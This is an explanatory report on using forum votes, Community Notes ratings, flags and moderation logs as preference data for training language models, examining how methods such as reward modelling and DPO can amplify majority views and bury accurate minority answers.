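# Community Votes and Flags as AI Training Data, and the Risk of Suppressing Dissent

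## What votes and flags record, and how they reach a model

In online communities, readers vote answers up or down, volunteers rate fact-checking notes, users report posts that seem to break the rules, and moderators remove some of those posts. Developers of language models collect records of these actions as evidence of which answers people prefer, and use them to train models to give more answers like those.

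Training on votes works well when a community favours correct answers. But when most voters are wrong, the model can learn to rate the right answer lower, even in conversations with people who never visited that community. Anyone who builds or judges such a dataset therefore needs to know what each record measures and whose judgement it leaves out.

### Four kinds of record

A **vote** is one user's click for or against a post or an answer, and its meaning varies by site. According to *What Is Reddit?*, an upvote on that discussion site means that the user likes the content or at least thinks others should see it. The company behind Stack Overflow, a question site for programmers, gives narrower criteria in its help page *Why is voting important*, telling users to upvote posts that show research effort and are useful and clear. The company hopes that voting will also help readers spot inaccurate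 content, but a voter can follow the instruction for upvotes and reward a clear answer without checking its accuracy.

Sites usually display the net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. Twelve upvotes and four downvotes give a net score of 8, as do 108 upvotes and 100 downvotes, so the net score alone doesn't show how divided the voters were. Some Reddit communities switch downvotes off, and users cast far more upvotes even where both are available. A low score may therefore mean only that few people voted. The data also omits people who read without voting, so a reader who disagreed and moved on looks the same as someone who never saw the post.

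**Ratings of Community Notes** come from a smaller and more formal group. Community Notes is the programme on X, formerly Twitter, in which users attach short explanatory notes to posts they think are misleading. Other contributors rate each note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X gives a note helpful status and shows it publicly when enough contributors who usually disagree approve of it, a form of scoring called bridging. An X representative told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that raters consider a note's helpfulness, the quality of its citation, whether it addresses the post's claim, its clarity and the neutrality of its language. A rater can therefore mark down an accurate note for a weak source or a partisan tone. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors to its programme also rate whether a note is helpful, and the company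 holds the note back until enough of them agree that it is.

X restricts who may rate notes. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a contributor needs an account active for at least six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules. A contributor's rater score rises when a rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not, and newcomers must reach a score of 5 before they can write notes. This rule presumably screens out careless raters, but it also makes it harder for people who often disagree with the outcome, rightly or wrongly, to become writers.

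Eligible raters vary widely in how active they are. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 184 million ratings by some 1.3 million people between January 2021 and December 2025. Roughly 20% of the raters supplied 80% of the ratings, so a dataset that counts each rating equally gives them most of the weight. On the subset of notes where the researchers could identify the political side of the noted post's author, the most active raters were also more polarised than the rest and repeatedly returned to posts by the same authors.

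Many others have left. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026, but only about 605,000 were active in the most recent month measured. Of the people who wrote notes in the first half of 2023, 46% were still active a year later and 29% by the first half of 2025. Old ratings stay in the public data after the raters leave, so a dataset can mix the judgements of several quite different groups of people.

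A developer who treats every unpublished note as a rejected one would mislabel the great majority of them. Among notes written since January 2024, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% had helpful status and 87.1% still needed more ratings, so raters had judged only about 3.5% not helpful. Some of the undecided notes have attracted few raters. Columbia Journalism Review reports that others are stuck because raters who disagree on the issue never reach a consensus.

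A **flag** is a user's report that a post breaks the rules or should be reviewed. It concerns conduct or policy, which may have little to do with accuracy. X treats the two separately. Anyone can report a note that breaks the platform's rules, while a post that carries a note stays up unless it breaks a rule. Most sites have no button for marking a post as acceptable, so a hundred flags look the same whether two hundred people or two million saw the post and were content with it. The people who flag are often the motivated ones. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a finding that contributors with strong political motives flag twice as many posts as others, with no notable decline in the quality of their flags. Individual flags may therefore be sound even though the choice of targets is lopsided.

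A **removal** is a moderator's or platform's decision to take a post down, as recorded in a moderation log. Volunteer moderators, paid staff and automatic filters all produce these entries. The decision is about whether a post breaks a rule, and the rules can cover tone, topic and duplication as well as falsehood. A log may keep the action and a stated reason but lose the text, so nobody can later check whether the removed post was right. Banned users are missing from all later data, as are posts that people never wrote because they expected them to be removed.

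### From a record to a trained model

Suppose a forum thread asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. One answer, with a net score of 40, warns that it does. Another, with a net score of 12, explains that studies have not found a link. A developer can turn this thread into a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with one labelled better than the other. The warning becomes the "chosen" answer and the correction becomes the "rejected" one. WorldPM, a preference model, was trained on pairs made from forum vote counts in this way. With ratings, a developer can pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one picked at random. With a moderation log, a removed reply can become the rejected answer and a surviving reply the chosen one.

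The label is relative. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models from preferences, Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. In the knuckle example, the chosen answer isn't even better, and the label doesn't show this.

The developer then uses many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number where the original would output text. To connect scores with preferences, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then:

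P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that someone prefers A to B is e raised to A's score, divided by the sum of e raised to A's score and e raised to B's score. Lambert shows that only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

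Training adjusts the model to raise the probability it assigns to the recorded winner of each pair. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the model gives the winner 88%, the penalty is about 0.13; if it gives the winner 12%, the penalty is about 2.1 and the correction is larger. Over many pairs, the model learns which features tend to accompany winning, and it can then score answers that nobody has voted on. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists some of what this single score combines, including helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotators' culture and the interface they used. The score can easily also reflect agreement with what most voters already believe.

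The last step trains the language model itself, usually by reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

This step can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the ideal solution, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to one. Suppose that 70% of voters prefer the knuckle warning, that the 30% who prefer the correction are right, and that the reward model matches this split exactly. The score gap is then about 0.85. With β at 0.1, a language model that began equally likely to give either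 answer would end up giving the warning nearly 4,800 times for each time it gave the correction. Real training only approximates the ideal solution, and a larger β reduces the effect.

Rafailov and colleagues remark that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of people hold without repeating it in half of its answers. They look to preference training to keep the model from repeating it, but that can work only if the people who supply the preferences do not share the misconception.

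Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which their paper introduced, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly so that the chosen answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and, as Lambert explains, optimises the same objective, so a mislabelled pair pushes the model towards the worse answer here too.

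### Why developers want these records

Paid preference data are expensive. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 for perhaps six weeks of deliveries, and expects a team to discard much of the early batches. Large programmes cost millions. Vendors have limited capacity and tend to favour big or well-known customers, so a new team may struggle to buy good data even if it can pay. By contrast, X offers its notes and ratings for download, and public forums hold years of votes that users cast for their own reasons.

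The other attraction of votes is the voters' expertise. Programmers vote on programming answers and hobbyists vote on questions about their hobby, whereas a hired annotator may be comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject. It is reasonable to expect voters to know more, but this needs checking for each community because sites rarely record what a voter knows.

Lambert reports that preference training works best on answers written by the model being trained or a closely related one. People write forum answers, and their style differs from the model's. These cheap records may therefore improve the model less per pair than paid ones, even when every label is right.

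### Three ways the records can fail

An accurate minority answer is correct by an independent standard, but most voters in the community reject it. The knuckle correction is an example. In such cases, the dataset contains both answers and all the votes, and the only fault is that the label favors the wrong answer. A developer who can check the answers can find and reverse the error.

Dissent may also be missing from the data because moderators removed it or nobody posted it. If moderators had removed the correction within an hour, or if its author had seen what happened to earlier sceptics and kept quiet, there would be no pair to relabel. Reweighting votes cannot recover a missing answer, so the developer has to look elsewhere, for instance in archived copies made before the removal or in a different community that discussed the same question.

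Brigading is voting or flagging by a group that coordinates to raise or bury content. Suppose forty people agree in a private chat to downvote the correction, on a thread that normally draws thirty votes. The resulting score looks like the community's opinion, although most of the community never expressed one. To detect brigading, a developer needs to know who voted and when, which can't be worked out from a net score.

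All three leave the trained model with the same gap, but they need different repairs, and repairing one can make another worse. Giving extra weight to small groups of dissenters would help an outvoted expert, but it would equally help a small organised group, which may look much like a sincere minority in the data. A developer can't work out which repair to make from a test that shows only that minority answers do badly.

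Many downvoted answers are wrong, rude or irrelevant, and a model trained on a dataset that promoted all of them would learn a lot of nonsense. Each test therefore needs a standard of accuracy that does not depend on the votes. For a programming answer, that might be whether the code runs and passes its tests. For a medical claim, it might be the judgment of a panel of specialists who read the text without seeing its score. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals rated 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% of them accurate. To find accurate notes that were outvoted, a similar panel would have to read notes that raters had marked not helpful and count how many were accurate.

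Some questions have no such standard. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. A minority's tastes can still lose out on these questions, but a test of accuracy can't measure that loss. These questions are worth separating from the factual ones before testing, since a single forum may contain many of both.

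## Turning votes into preference pairs

A forum thread can have dozens of answers and thousands of votes, while a preference pair contains only two answers and a record of which one won. To make a pair from a thread, a developer has to choose a forum, pick two answers, decide how big a vote lead counts as a win, and decide what to do if one answer had longer to collect votes. Each choice affects whether an accurate minority answer enters the data as a loser, as a winner, or not at all.

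### Which forum

Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early large attempt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted a reward model that could learn from a small set of paid comparisons, so they first trained it on millions of public pairs, a stage they called preference model pretraining. Stack Exchange, the network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow, supplied 5.8 million pairs, Wikipedia 1.4 million and Reddit 1.1 million. In the Wikipedia pairs, the version of a page after an editor reverted suspected vandalism counted as the better one.

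For Reddit, they used only about fifty subreddits (topic communities) that they believed had the best data. The list includes AskHistorians, but also Showerthoughts and mildlyinteresting, where votes have little to do with accuracy.

The extra stage helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) do better on tests of summarising, common sense and ethics when they had only 500 paid pairs to learn from. When the researchers replaced the forum's ranking of answers with a simple split into good and bad answers, accuracy after 500 paid pairs was about 5 points higher. They suspect that a model that has learned one community's ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another.

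The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), last updated in 2023, is more selective, with about 385,000 pairs from 18 subreddits, including askscience, askculinary and legaladvice. The researchers looked for large communities that value helpful answers and expect some objectivity. Even so, they warn in the dataset card that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one. Answers usually lack citations, they note, except in askhistorians, where strict moderators expect sources. They report that a model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly on an unrelated one.

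SHP is still in use. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes training pairs from four of its subreddits and grades the results with SteamSHP, a reward model that the Stanford team trained partly on SHP. This is a reasonable way to measure agreement with Reddit voters, but it can't show whether accurate minority answers were lost, because SteamSHP was trained on the same votes. Stanford NLP's successor dataset, *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange data and has more than a million examples.

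A developer can also train on pairs from many communities and tell the model which one each pair came from. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *COMPO*, collected about 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits on politics, gender, history, science and finance. They put the subreddit's name in front of each question and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. GPT-4 then judged which answers would earn more upvotes in the given subreddit. It favored the answers of the model given the subreddit's name over those of an otherwise similar model without it between 55% and 62% of the time, depending on the topic. Giving the model the wrong subreddit made its answers worse.

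Human annotators also preferred the version with the name, by 46.5% to 37.1%, with the rest tied. The margin was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority verdict about 70% of the time, so the automatic figures are rough. *VASTU* (2026), which tests whether models can predict which comments a subreddit will upvote, likewise finds that they struggle to recognise community values.

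A model given the subreddit's name can learn that one community accepts an answer another rejects, as when a medical subreddit upvotes the knuckle correction and a general one downvotes it. But the name doesn't help a doctor who is outvoted within the general subreddit. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each community as if its members agreed, because Reddit does not publish individual votes. They also warn that such models could reinforce echo chambers.

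*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the most direct comparison of forums. The team drew 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each resulting reward model scored the better answer higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Forum | Chatbot users' choices (PPE-Human) | Answers checked for correctness (PPE-Objective) | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
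|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

Stack Exchange came first on every test. Its lead was smallest on the two PPE tests. On one of these, the test closest to measuring accuracy, it beat Reddit by less than 3 points. The comparison shows that the choice of forum matters a good deal, and that a developer should not assume results from one forum will hold on another. It doesn't show that Stack Exchange voters have better judgement, since the sites also differ in their questions, moderation and answer length.

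### Which two answers

Most threads yield no pairs. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply, and that many replies have no upvotes. From each remaining thread, they randomly picked two answers with different net scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as chosen. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote.

The losing answer in such a pair may still be a good one. One of the team's published training examples is a mathematics question about whether every continuous function on the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The chosen answer, with 16 votes, gives a counterexample. The rejected answer, with 6, gives a correct condition for when an extension does exist. Readers may have had good reason to prefer the counterexample, which answers the question more directly, but "rejected" does not mean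 that the other answer is wrong.

Filters determine which dissenting answers can appear in the dataset. In SHP, a comment's score is its net votes plus one, and only comments with a score of at least 2 are included. An answer that the community voted below zero therefore never appears, even as the losing answer in a pair. The model isn't directly trained against it, but nobody can find it in the dataset and correct the label. Askell and colleagues kept such answers and gave them all the lowest possible score, so they could enter a pair only as the loser.

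The number of pairs per thread matters too. Fifty answers can form 1,225 pairs, and an accurate answer at the bottom of the list would be labeled the worse one in 49 of them. One mistaken thread could therefore outweigh many sound ones. The Stanford team read at most 50 comments per post and suggests limiting the number of pairs from each post during training. Kumar and colleagues kept at most five. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, presumably to reduce the influence of length on which comment was preferred.

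### How large a lead

An answer that leads by one vote may owe the lead to chance. Askell and colleagues dealt with this on Stack Exchange by scoring answers on a logarithmic scale:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Two answers form a pair only if these scores differ. Unaccepted answers with 11 to 21 upvotes all get a score of 4, so they can't be paired with each other. The more upvotes two answers have, the larger the gap between them must be to form a pair. The asker's acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its upvotes would.

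Stanford's card instead recommends filtering pairs by score ratio, such as keeping only those in which the winner's score is at least twice the loser's. In a test on the cooking subreddit, a model trained on this smaller set, with no more than five pairs per post, predicted votes more accurately for pairs with closer scores and no less accurately for the rest. Kumar and colleagues used the same minimum ratio.

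Wang and colleagues, by contrast, set no minimum vote difference for *WorldPM* because they concluded that the size of the difference does not affect performance. As the appendix describes, they sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in net score, trained a model on each group, and compared the models on the same five tests. Accuracy on the answers checked for correctness was 59.4% for differences of 1 or 2 votes and 60.5% for differences of 11 or more. Between the same two groups, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 85.2% on RewardBench and fell from 75.2% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

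The two findings may be compatible. The Stanford researchers measured how well a model predicts Reddit votes, while the Qwen team measured performance on outside tests. The two teams also defined a vote lead differently. A two-vote difference could be 3 against 1, which meets a twofold minimum, or 102 against 100, which does not.

Neither experiment checked whether answers with larger leads are more often accurate. In the knuckle thread, the mistaken warning leads 40 to 12, so the pair easily passes the twofold test. A high minimum removes threads where the accurate minority answer came close and keeps those where hardly anyone supported it. A developer who raises the minimum to get cleaner labels should therefore check a sample of the surviving pairs against an independent standard.

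### Answers posted at different times

An answer posted in the first hour may collect votes from thousands of people who never return to see the later ones. To correct for this, SHP counts a comment as preferred only if it is newer than the other comment and has a higher score. A newer comment that scores higher has done so despite having less exposure. When the older comment scores higher, its lead might come from exposure alone, so SHP excludes the pair.

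One line in the numbered selection criteria on Stanford's card reverses this order. The card's explanation elsewhere and its description of the time field both give the intended rule, that the winner must be the later comment. Kumar and colleagues, who copied the method, require the same. Anyone rebuilding the dataset should follow this rule.

If the knuckle warning went up at nine and the correction at noon, the rule discards the pair, so the correction isn't wrongly labeled as the worse answer. If the correction went up first and the warning still got more votes, the rule keeps the pair and marks the wrong answer as preferred. The rule can remove an unfair advantage in exposure, but it can't help when voters saw both answers and chose the wrong one. It also doesn't remove herding, the tendency of voters to follow the votes already visible, which the card lists as a separate limitation.

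*WorldPM* allows any two answers with different net scores to form a pair, regardless of which was posted first. This yields far more data, but in some pairs the preferred answer will have scored higher because more people saw it.

### The best evidence that votes work

After comparing the forums, Wang and colleagues collected as many Stack Exchange pairs as they could, about 15 million. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. They then evaluated the models on twelve outside test sets with the Bradley-Terry loss used in training, where lower values are better.

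In three of these sets, which the team calls adversarial, one answer looks good but contains a planted factual error, leaves something out or misses the point of the question. Models of all sizes got steadily better at spotting such answers as the training data grew. Six objective sets pair a correct answer with an incorrect one on mathematics, coding, science and following instructions. Results on these sets depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none, the middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the largest improved on all six.

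This is the strongest case for using votes. Training on 15 million preference pairs from Stack Exchange made a large model better at telling right answers from wrong ones on unrelated tests, even though nobody told it which answers were correct. The benefit doesn't seem to depend on programmers and mathematicians. In a smaller experiment, three models trained separately on Stack Overflow, the mathematics site and the network's 170 or so other sites had accuracies of 63.0%, 62.0% and 62.0% on the answers checked for correctness.

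The remaining three sets contain subjective judgements by chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4. More forum data did not improve results on these. The team suspects that style is part of the reason. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of the held-out forum pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. The second figure rose as training went on, so the model came to rely less on length. Chatbot users and GPT-4 often favour longer answers, so a model that has stopped favouring them will match their judgements less often. But adjusting for length and formatting did not reveal a benefit from more data, and the team leaves the question open.

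Forum training also helped when a developer later added paid data. With about 7,000 paid pairs, starting from the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM raised accuracy on one set of mathematics pairs from 69.9% to 77.2%. With 800,000 further pairs, the gains were smaller and a few scores fell. When the team used a WorldPM-based reward model to train a language model, the score on its internal coding test rose from 56.6 to 64.5.

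None of these tests singles out questions that most voters are wrong about. They all report averages, which can rise even as answers to those questions get worse. Suppose a common misconception affects 5% of the questions in a test. If forum training lowers accuracy on those by 30 points and raises it by 5 points on the rest, overall accuracy still rises by more than 3 points. The experiments don't show whether anything like this happened.

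In an experiment described in the appendix, the team ran forum pairs through an existing reward model and selected those in which it gave the higher score to the answer that had lost the vote. A model trained only on these pairs picked the correct answer in about 36% of the objective tests, well below the 50% it would get by guessing. Training on at least some vote labels can therefore lead a model to prefer incorrect answers. This doesn't prove that the voters were wrong in those threads, since the model may have learned some feature of style that happens to go with errors in the tests.

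Removing such pairs raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but made little difference on Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues still argue against the filter. They regard the contradictory pairs as real human preferences, and point out that filtering mostly trains the new model to imitate the old one. Their objection has some merit, because a filter based on a reward model that has learned a popular misconception would remove the pairs in which voters were right. It might be better to send a sample of the disputed pairs to specialists.

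### What the label leaves out

The label comes from net scores, so it doesn't show how divided the voters were. An answer with 1,000 upvotes and 990 downvotes has the same net score, 10, as an answer with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, so both get the same label when paired with an answer that has a net score of 4.

The label also hides the gap between the two net scores. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from SHP, a thread about cutting the sugar in recipes, whose comments scored 101, 15, 14 and 9. A standard dataset treats 15 against 14 the same as 101 against 9. *VPO* replaces the all-or-nothing label with an estimated probability, 0.52 for the first pair and 0.91 for the second, which is one of several ways to keep disagreement in the data. But only SHP's net scores were available, and these already combine upvotes with downvotes. They also don't show how many people preferred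 one answer to the other, since one reader can upvote both.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual analysis of reward models, which assumes that labels are samples from a population's preferences. If 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, then about 45 of every 100 labels should favour B. A dataset built from net scores instead adds up the votes first and records only the winner, so the minority's preference for B is lost before training starts.

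The 55% case shows what this does to a reward model. Write g for the gap between the scores of A and B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct gap for a 55% preference is:

g = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

With 55 labels for A and 45 for B, the average penalty is lowest at this gap, because any larger gap raises the penalty on the 45 labels by more than it lowers the penalty on the 55. If every such pair is instead labeled "A wins", the penalty is about 0.60 at a gap of 0.2, 0.13 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so no finite gap is best. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem and adds that the language model then overfits, no matter how strongly it is penalized for departing from its starting point.

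In practice the gap stops growing, because developers often train on each pair only once and pairs from other threads pull the scores in other directions. But the size of the gap then depends on details such as how long the training ran, rather than on how many people agreed.

Correct scores would not solve the whole problem, because the last step of training exaggerates them, as it did with the 70% majority in the knuckle example. In terms of odds, the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues give is:

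odds after training = odds before training × exp(g/β)

If the model starts at even odds, the gap is the correct 0.20, and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the odds of answer A become exp(2.0), or about 7.4 to 1. The model then gives answer A about 88% of the time, although only 55% of people prefer it.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves for the general two-answer case that training raises the population's odds to the power 1/β. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, the 55% majority would get odds of about 500 million to 1. The model would reproduce the 55-45 split only at β = 1.

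The 88% figure depends on four assumptions: there are only two possible answers, the reward model has learned the split exactly, training reaches the ideal solution, and the model initially favors neither answer. The last assumption matters a great deal, because a model that initially gave the minority answer B 80% of the time would end up giving it about 35% of the time. Prior knowledge therefore offers some protection, but not enough in this example to keep B the more common answer.

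A model that almost never gave B to begin with would stop giving it altogether. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this extreme case preference collapse and reports that it occurred in experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

Exaggerating the majority is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that if people disagree only because some of them made careless mistakes, favouring the majority removes the mistakes. In one widely used set of paid comparisons, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. A developer who expects similar errors in forum votes may accept 88%. But the result would also be 88% if the 45% were the people who know the subject.

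## Testing whether vote totals follow accuracy

Training that exaggerates the majority view does little harm if the majority is nearly always right. A developer therefore needs to know how often a community's voters are right, and on which questions. The theory of majority voting gives conditions under which a crowd is more accurate than its individual members, but forum votes violate several of those conditions.

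### When a majority can be trusted

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a result now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Each voter has the same probability p of choosing the right answer, and no voter's choice affects another's. With an odd number of voters, n, the probability of a correct majority is:

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

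k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they are a majority.

| Voters | Majority right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
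| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A large crowd magnifies a small tendency among voters to be right or wrong. The vote total doesn't show which tendency voters have on a given question, because a landslide of a given size is equally likely in either case.

Most communities probably have questions of both kinds. Suppose voters are right 55% of the time on nine-tenths of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. With 101 voters on each question, the majority is right on about 78% of questions. With 1,001 voters it is right on about 90%, and adding more voters can't raise that figure because it makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the remaining tenth. Nearly all the remaining errors in the busiest threads would therefore be popular misconceptions.

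A simulation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) had a similar result. The simulated voters were right 75% of the time on average, and the majority was right 86% of the time. If each voter had a 75% chance of being right on every question, the majority of a large crowd would almost never be wrong. The simulated majority was wrong more often because the simulation varied how misleading the evidence was from one question to the next, so most voters were wrong on some questions.

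They also found that art professionals did worse as a group than alone when judging whether a work was worth more than $30,000. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of being right, but the majority of the panel was right only 10% of the time. The researchers explain that everyone knows expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge again for each person who relies on it.

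Forum voting also departs from the theorem's conditions in simpler ways. Users can upvote both answers or neither, choose which threads to vote in, and often see the score before voting. Copying reduces the effective size of the crowd. If 99 voters form eleven groups of nine, and everyone in a group copies one member, the majority is no more accurate than a majority of eleven independent voters. If each of those eleven is right 55% of the time, their majority is right 63% of the time.

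### How earlier votes change later ones

Good comments tend to attract upvotes both early and late, so it is hard to tell from a vote log alone whether the early votes caused the later ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this in *Social Influence Bias* with a randomised experiment on a news site where users rate each other's comments. It covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers planted an upvote on some comments and a downvote on others, and left the rest alone.

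The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably than the first person to see a comment without a planted vote. Comments with a planted upvote ended with ratings 25% higher on average. A planted downvote also attracted further downvotes, but more users responded by upvoting the comment, which cancelled the effect. Duncan Watts, who studies social influence, told MIT News that this asymmetry might reflect a general habit of voting positively on that site.

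The herding also depended on the topic, appearing in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun". It may therefore be less of a concern for a dataset of programming answers than for one of political answers.

Planted downvotes on Reddit had a lasting negative effect on scores. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) describe an experiment they ran between September 2013 and January 2014 on 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. Every two minutes, their programs picked a new post and a new comment and randomly gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The programs recorded the scores four days later, and the researchers subtracted their own votes.

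An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a downvote lowered the final score by 37%, while an upvote did not significantly change the average. The comment results matter more because developers who use Reddit data mostly build preference pairs from comments. But most comments received no votes, so the averages depend heavily on a few popular ones.

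Glenski and Weninger attribute much of the difference between the two sites to visibility. The news site sorted comments by recency. Reddit ranks them by votes and, at the time, showed only the top 200 by default. In a long thread, one early downvote may push a comment out of view, where few people will see it and correct the vote.

Ranking by score can also turn a tiny lead into a large one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is a single vote ahead. It takes the top position, where 80% of visitors read it, and only 20% scroll down to the other. If one reader in ten upvotes each answer they read, the scores after 1,000 visitors will be about 80 and 20. The pair passes the twofold test that the Stanford team recommends, although readers liked both answers equally. If the leading answer is also the newer one, the pair passes the team's timing rule too.

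A developer who has the full sequence of votes can try to remove these effects. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, model the chance that a vote on an answer is positive:

P(upvote) = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here q is the answer's quality, R is the share of positive votes it already had, L is its relative length, and D is its position on the page, with 1 at the top. The weights λ and β measure how strongly a community responds to earlier votes and to position, and ν measures the response to length within each question. After fitting the model, the researchers estimate how each answer would have done if earlier votes and position had been the same for every answer. An upvote for an answer far down the page counts for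 more than an upvote for one at the top, because it is harder to get.

On Stack Exchange, the adjusted rankings matched GPT-4o's ratings of answer quality better than the site's own rankings did. This is weak evidence about accuracy because GPT-4o may share popular misconceptions. The method also assumes that nothing except length affects both how the page presents an answer and the votes it gets, which the researchers list as a limitation. Even a perfect adjustment would only estimate what voters would think of an answer if the page presented all answers equally.

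Voters can also agree without herding. Liu and colleagues found high conformity in the mathematics communities and attribute this to the subject being exact and provable. People who check a proof independently will tend to vote the same way.

### Votes compared with an independent standard

Computer security allows a fairly clean test of votes, because experts can list in advance what makes code unsafe. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Fischer, Wang and colleagues collected Stack Overflow answers about Java security whose code appeared in similar form more than once on the site. They checked the code by hand for faults such as broken encryption methods or a setting that accepts any security certificate, and labelled 785 answers secure and 644 insecure.

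The insecure answers had an average score of 14, against 5 for the secure ones. A few very popular answers can produce such a gap even if voters don't generally prefer insecure code. A test based on the ranking of scores found no significant difference (p = 0.97). The more cautious reading is that an answer's score was almost no guide to its security.

Askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones, so acceptance was no more informative than votes. The Anthropic and Qwen teams add to an answer's score when the asker accepts it, but this bonus would not have helped a model tell these answers apart.

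Fischer and colleagues suggest that voters reward code that gets rid of the immediate problem. When a program can't make a secure connection, the simplest fix is often to switch off the security check. Of 505 answers about such connections, 355 were insecure, and a voter who tried one of those 355 could honestly report that it worked.

An answer's age also affects its vote total, because older answers have had more time to collect votes. Some older answers used methods that experts considered acceptable until researchers broke them in 2011 and 2012. In one thread, the asker accepted an answer in 2011 that used an insecure encryption method, and nobody posted a secure answer until 2013. A dataset built today includes votes that people cast before the weakness was widely known. It would be sensible to check answers on fast-changing subjects against current knowledge, even where the original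 voters were well informed.

The study compares answers across the whole site, whereas a preference pair compares two answers in one thread. Voters might do better when a secure answer sits next to an insecure one. *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), an earlier study of code that people had copied into Android apps, found that questions with secure code scored higher than questions with insecure code. But people who upvote a question aren't necessarily recommending its code. The researchers also doubted that warnings about insecure answers affected those answers' scores much.

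The evidence for votes is somewhat stronger for comments on news sites. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, asked crowd workers to judge 171 comments as good or bad from the text alone, with ten workers for each comment. The share of upvotes accounted for 12% of the variation in these ratings. They also trained a simple model to predict the share of upvotes from a comment's words, and its predictions accounted for 25% of the variation in ratings.

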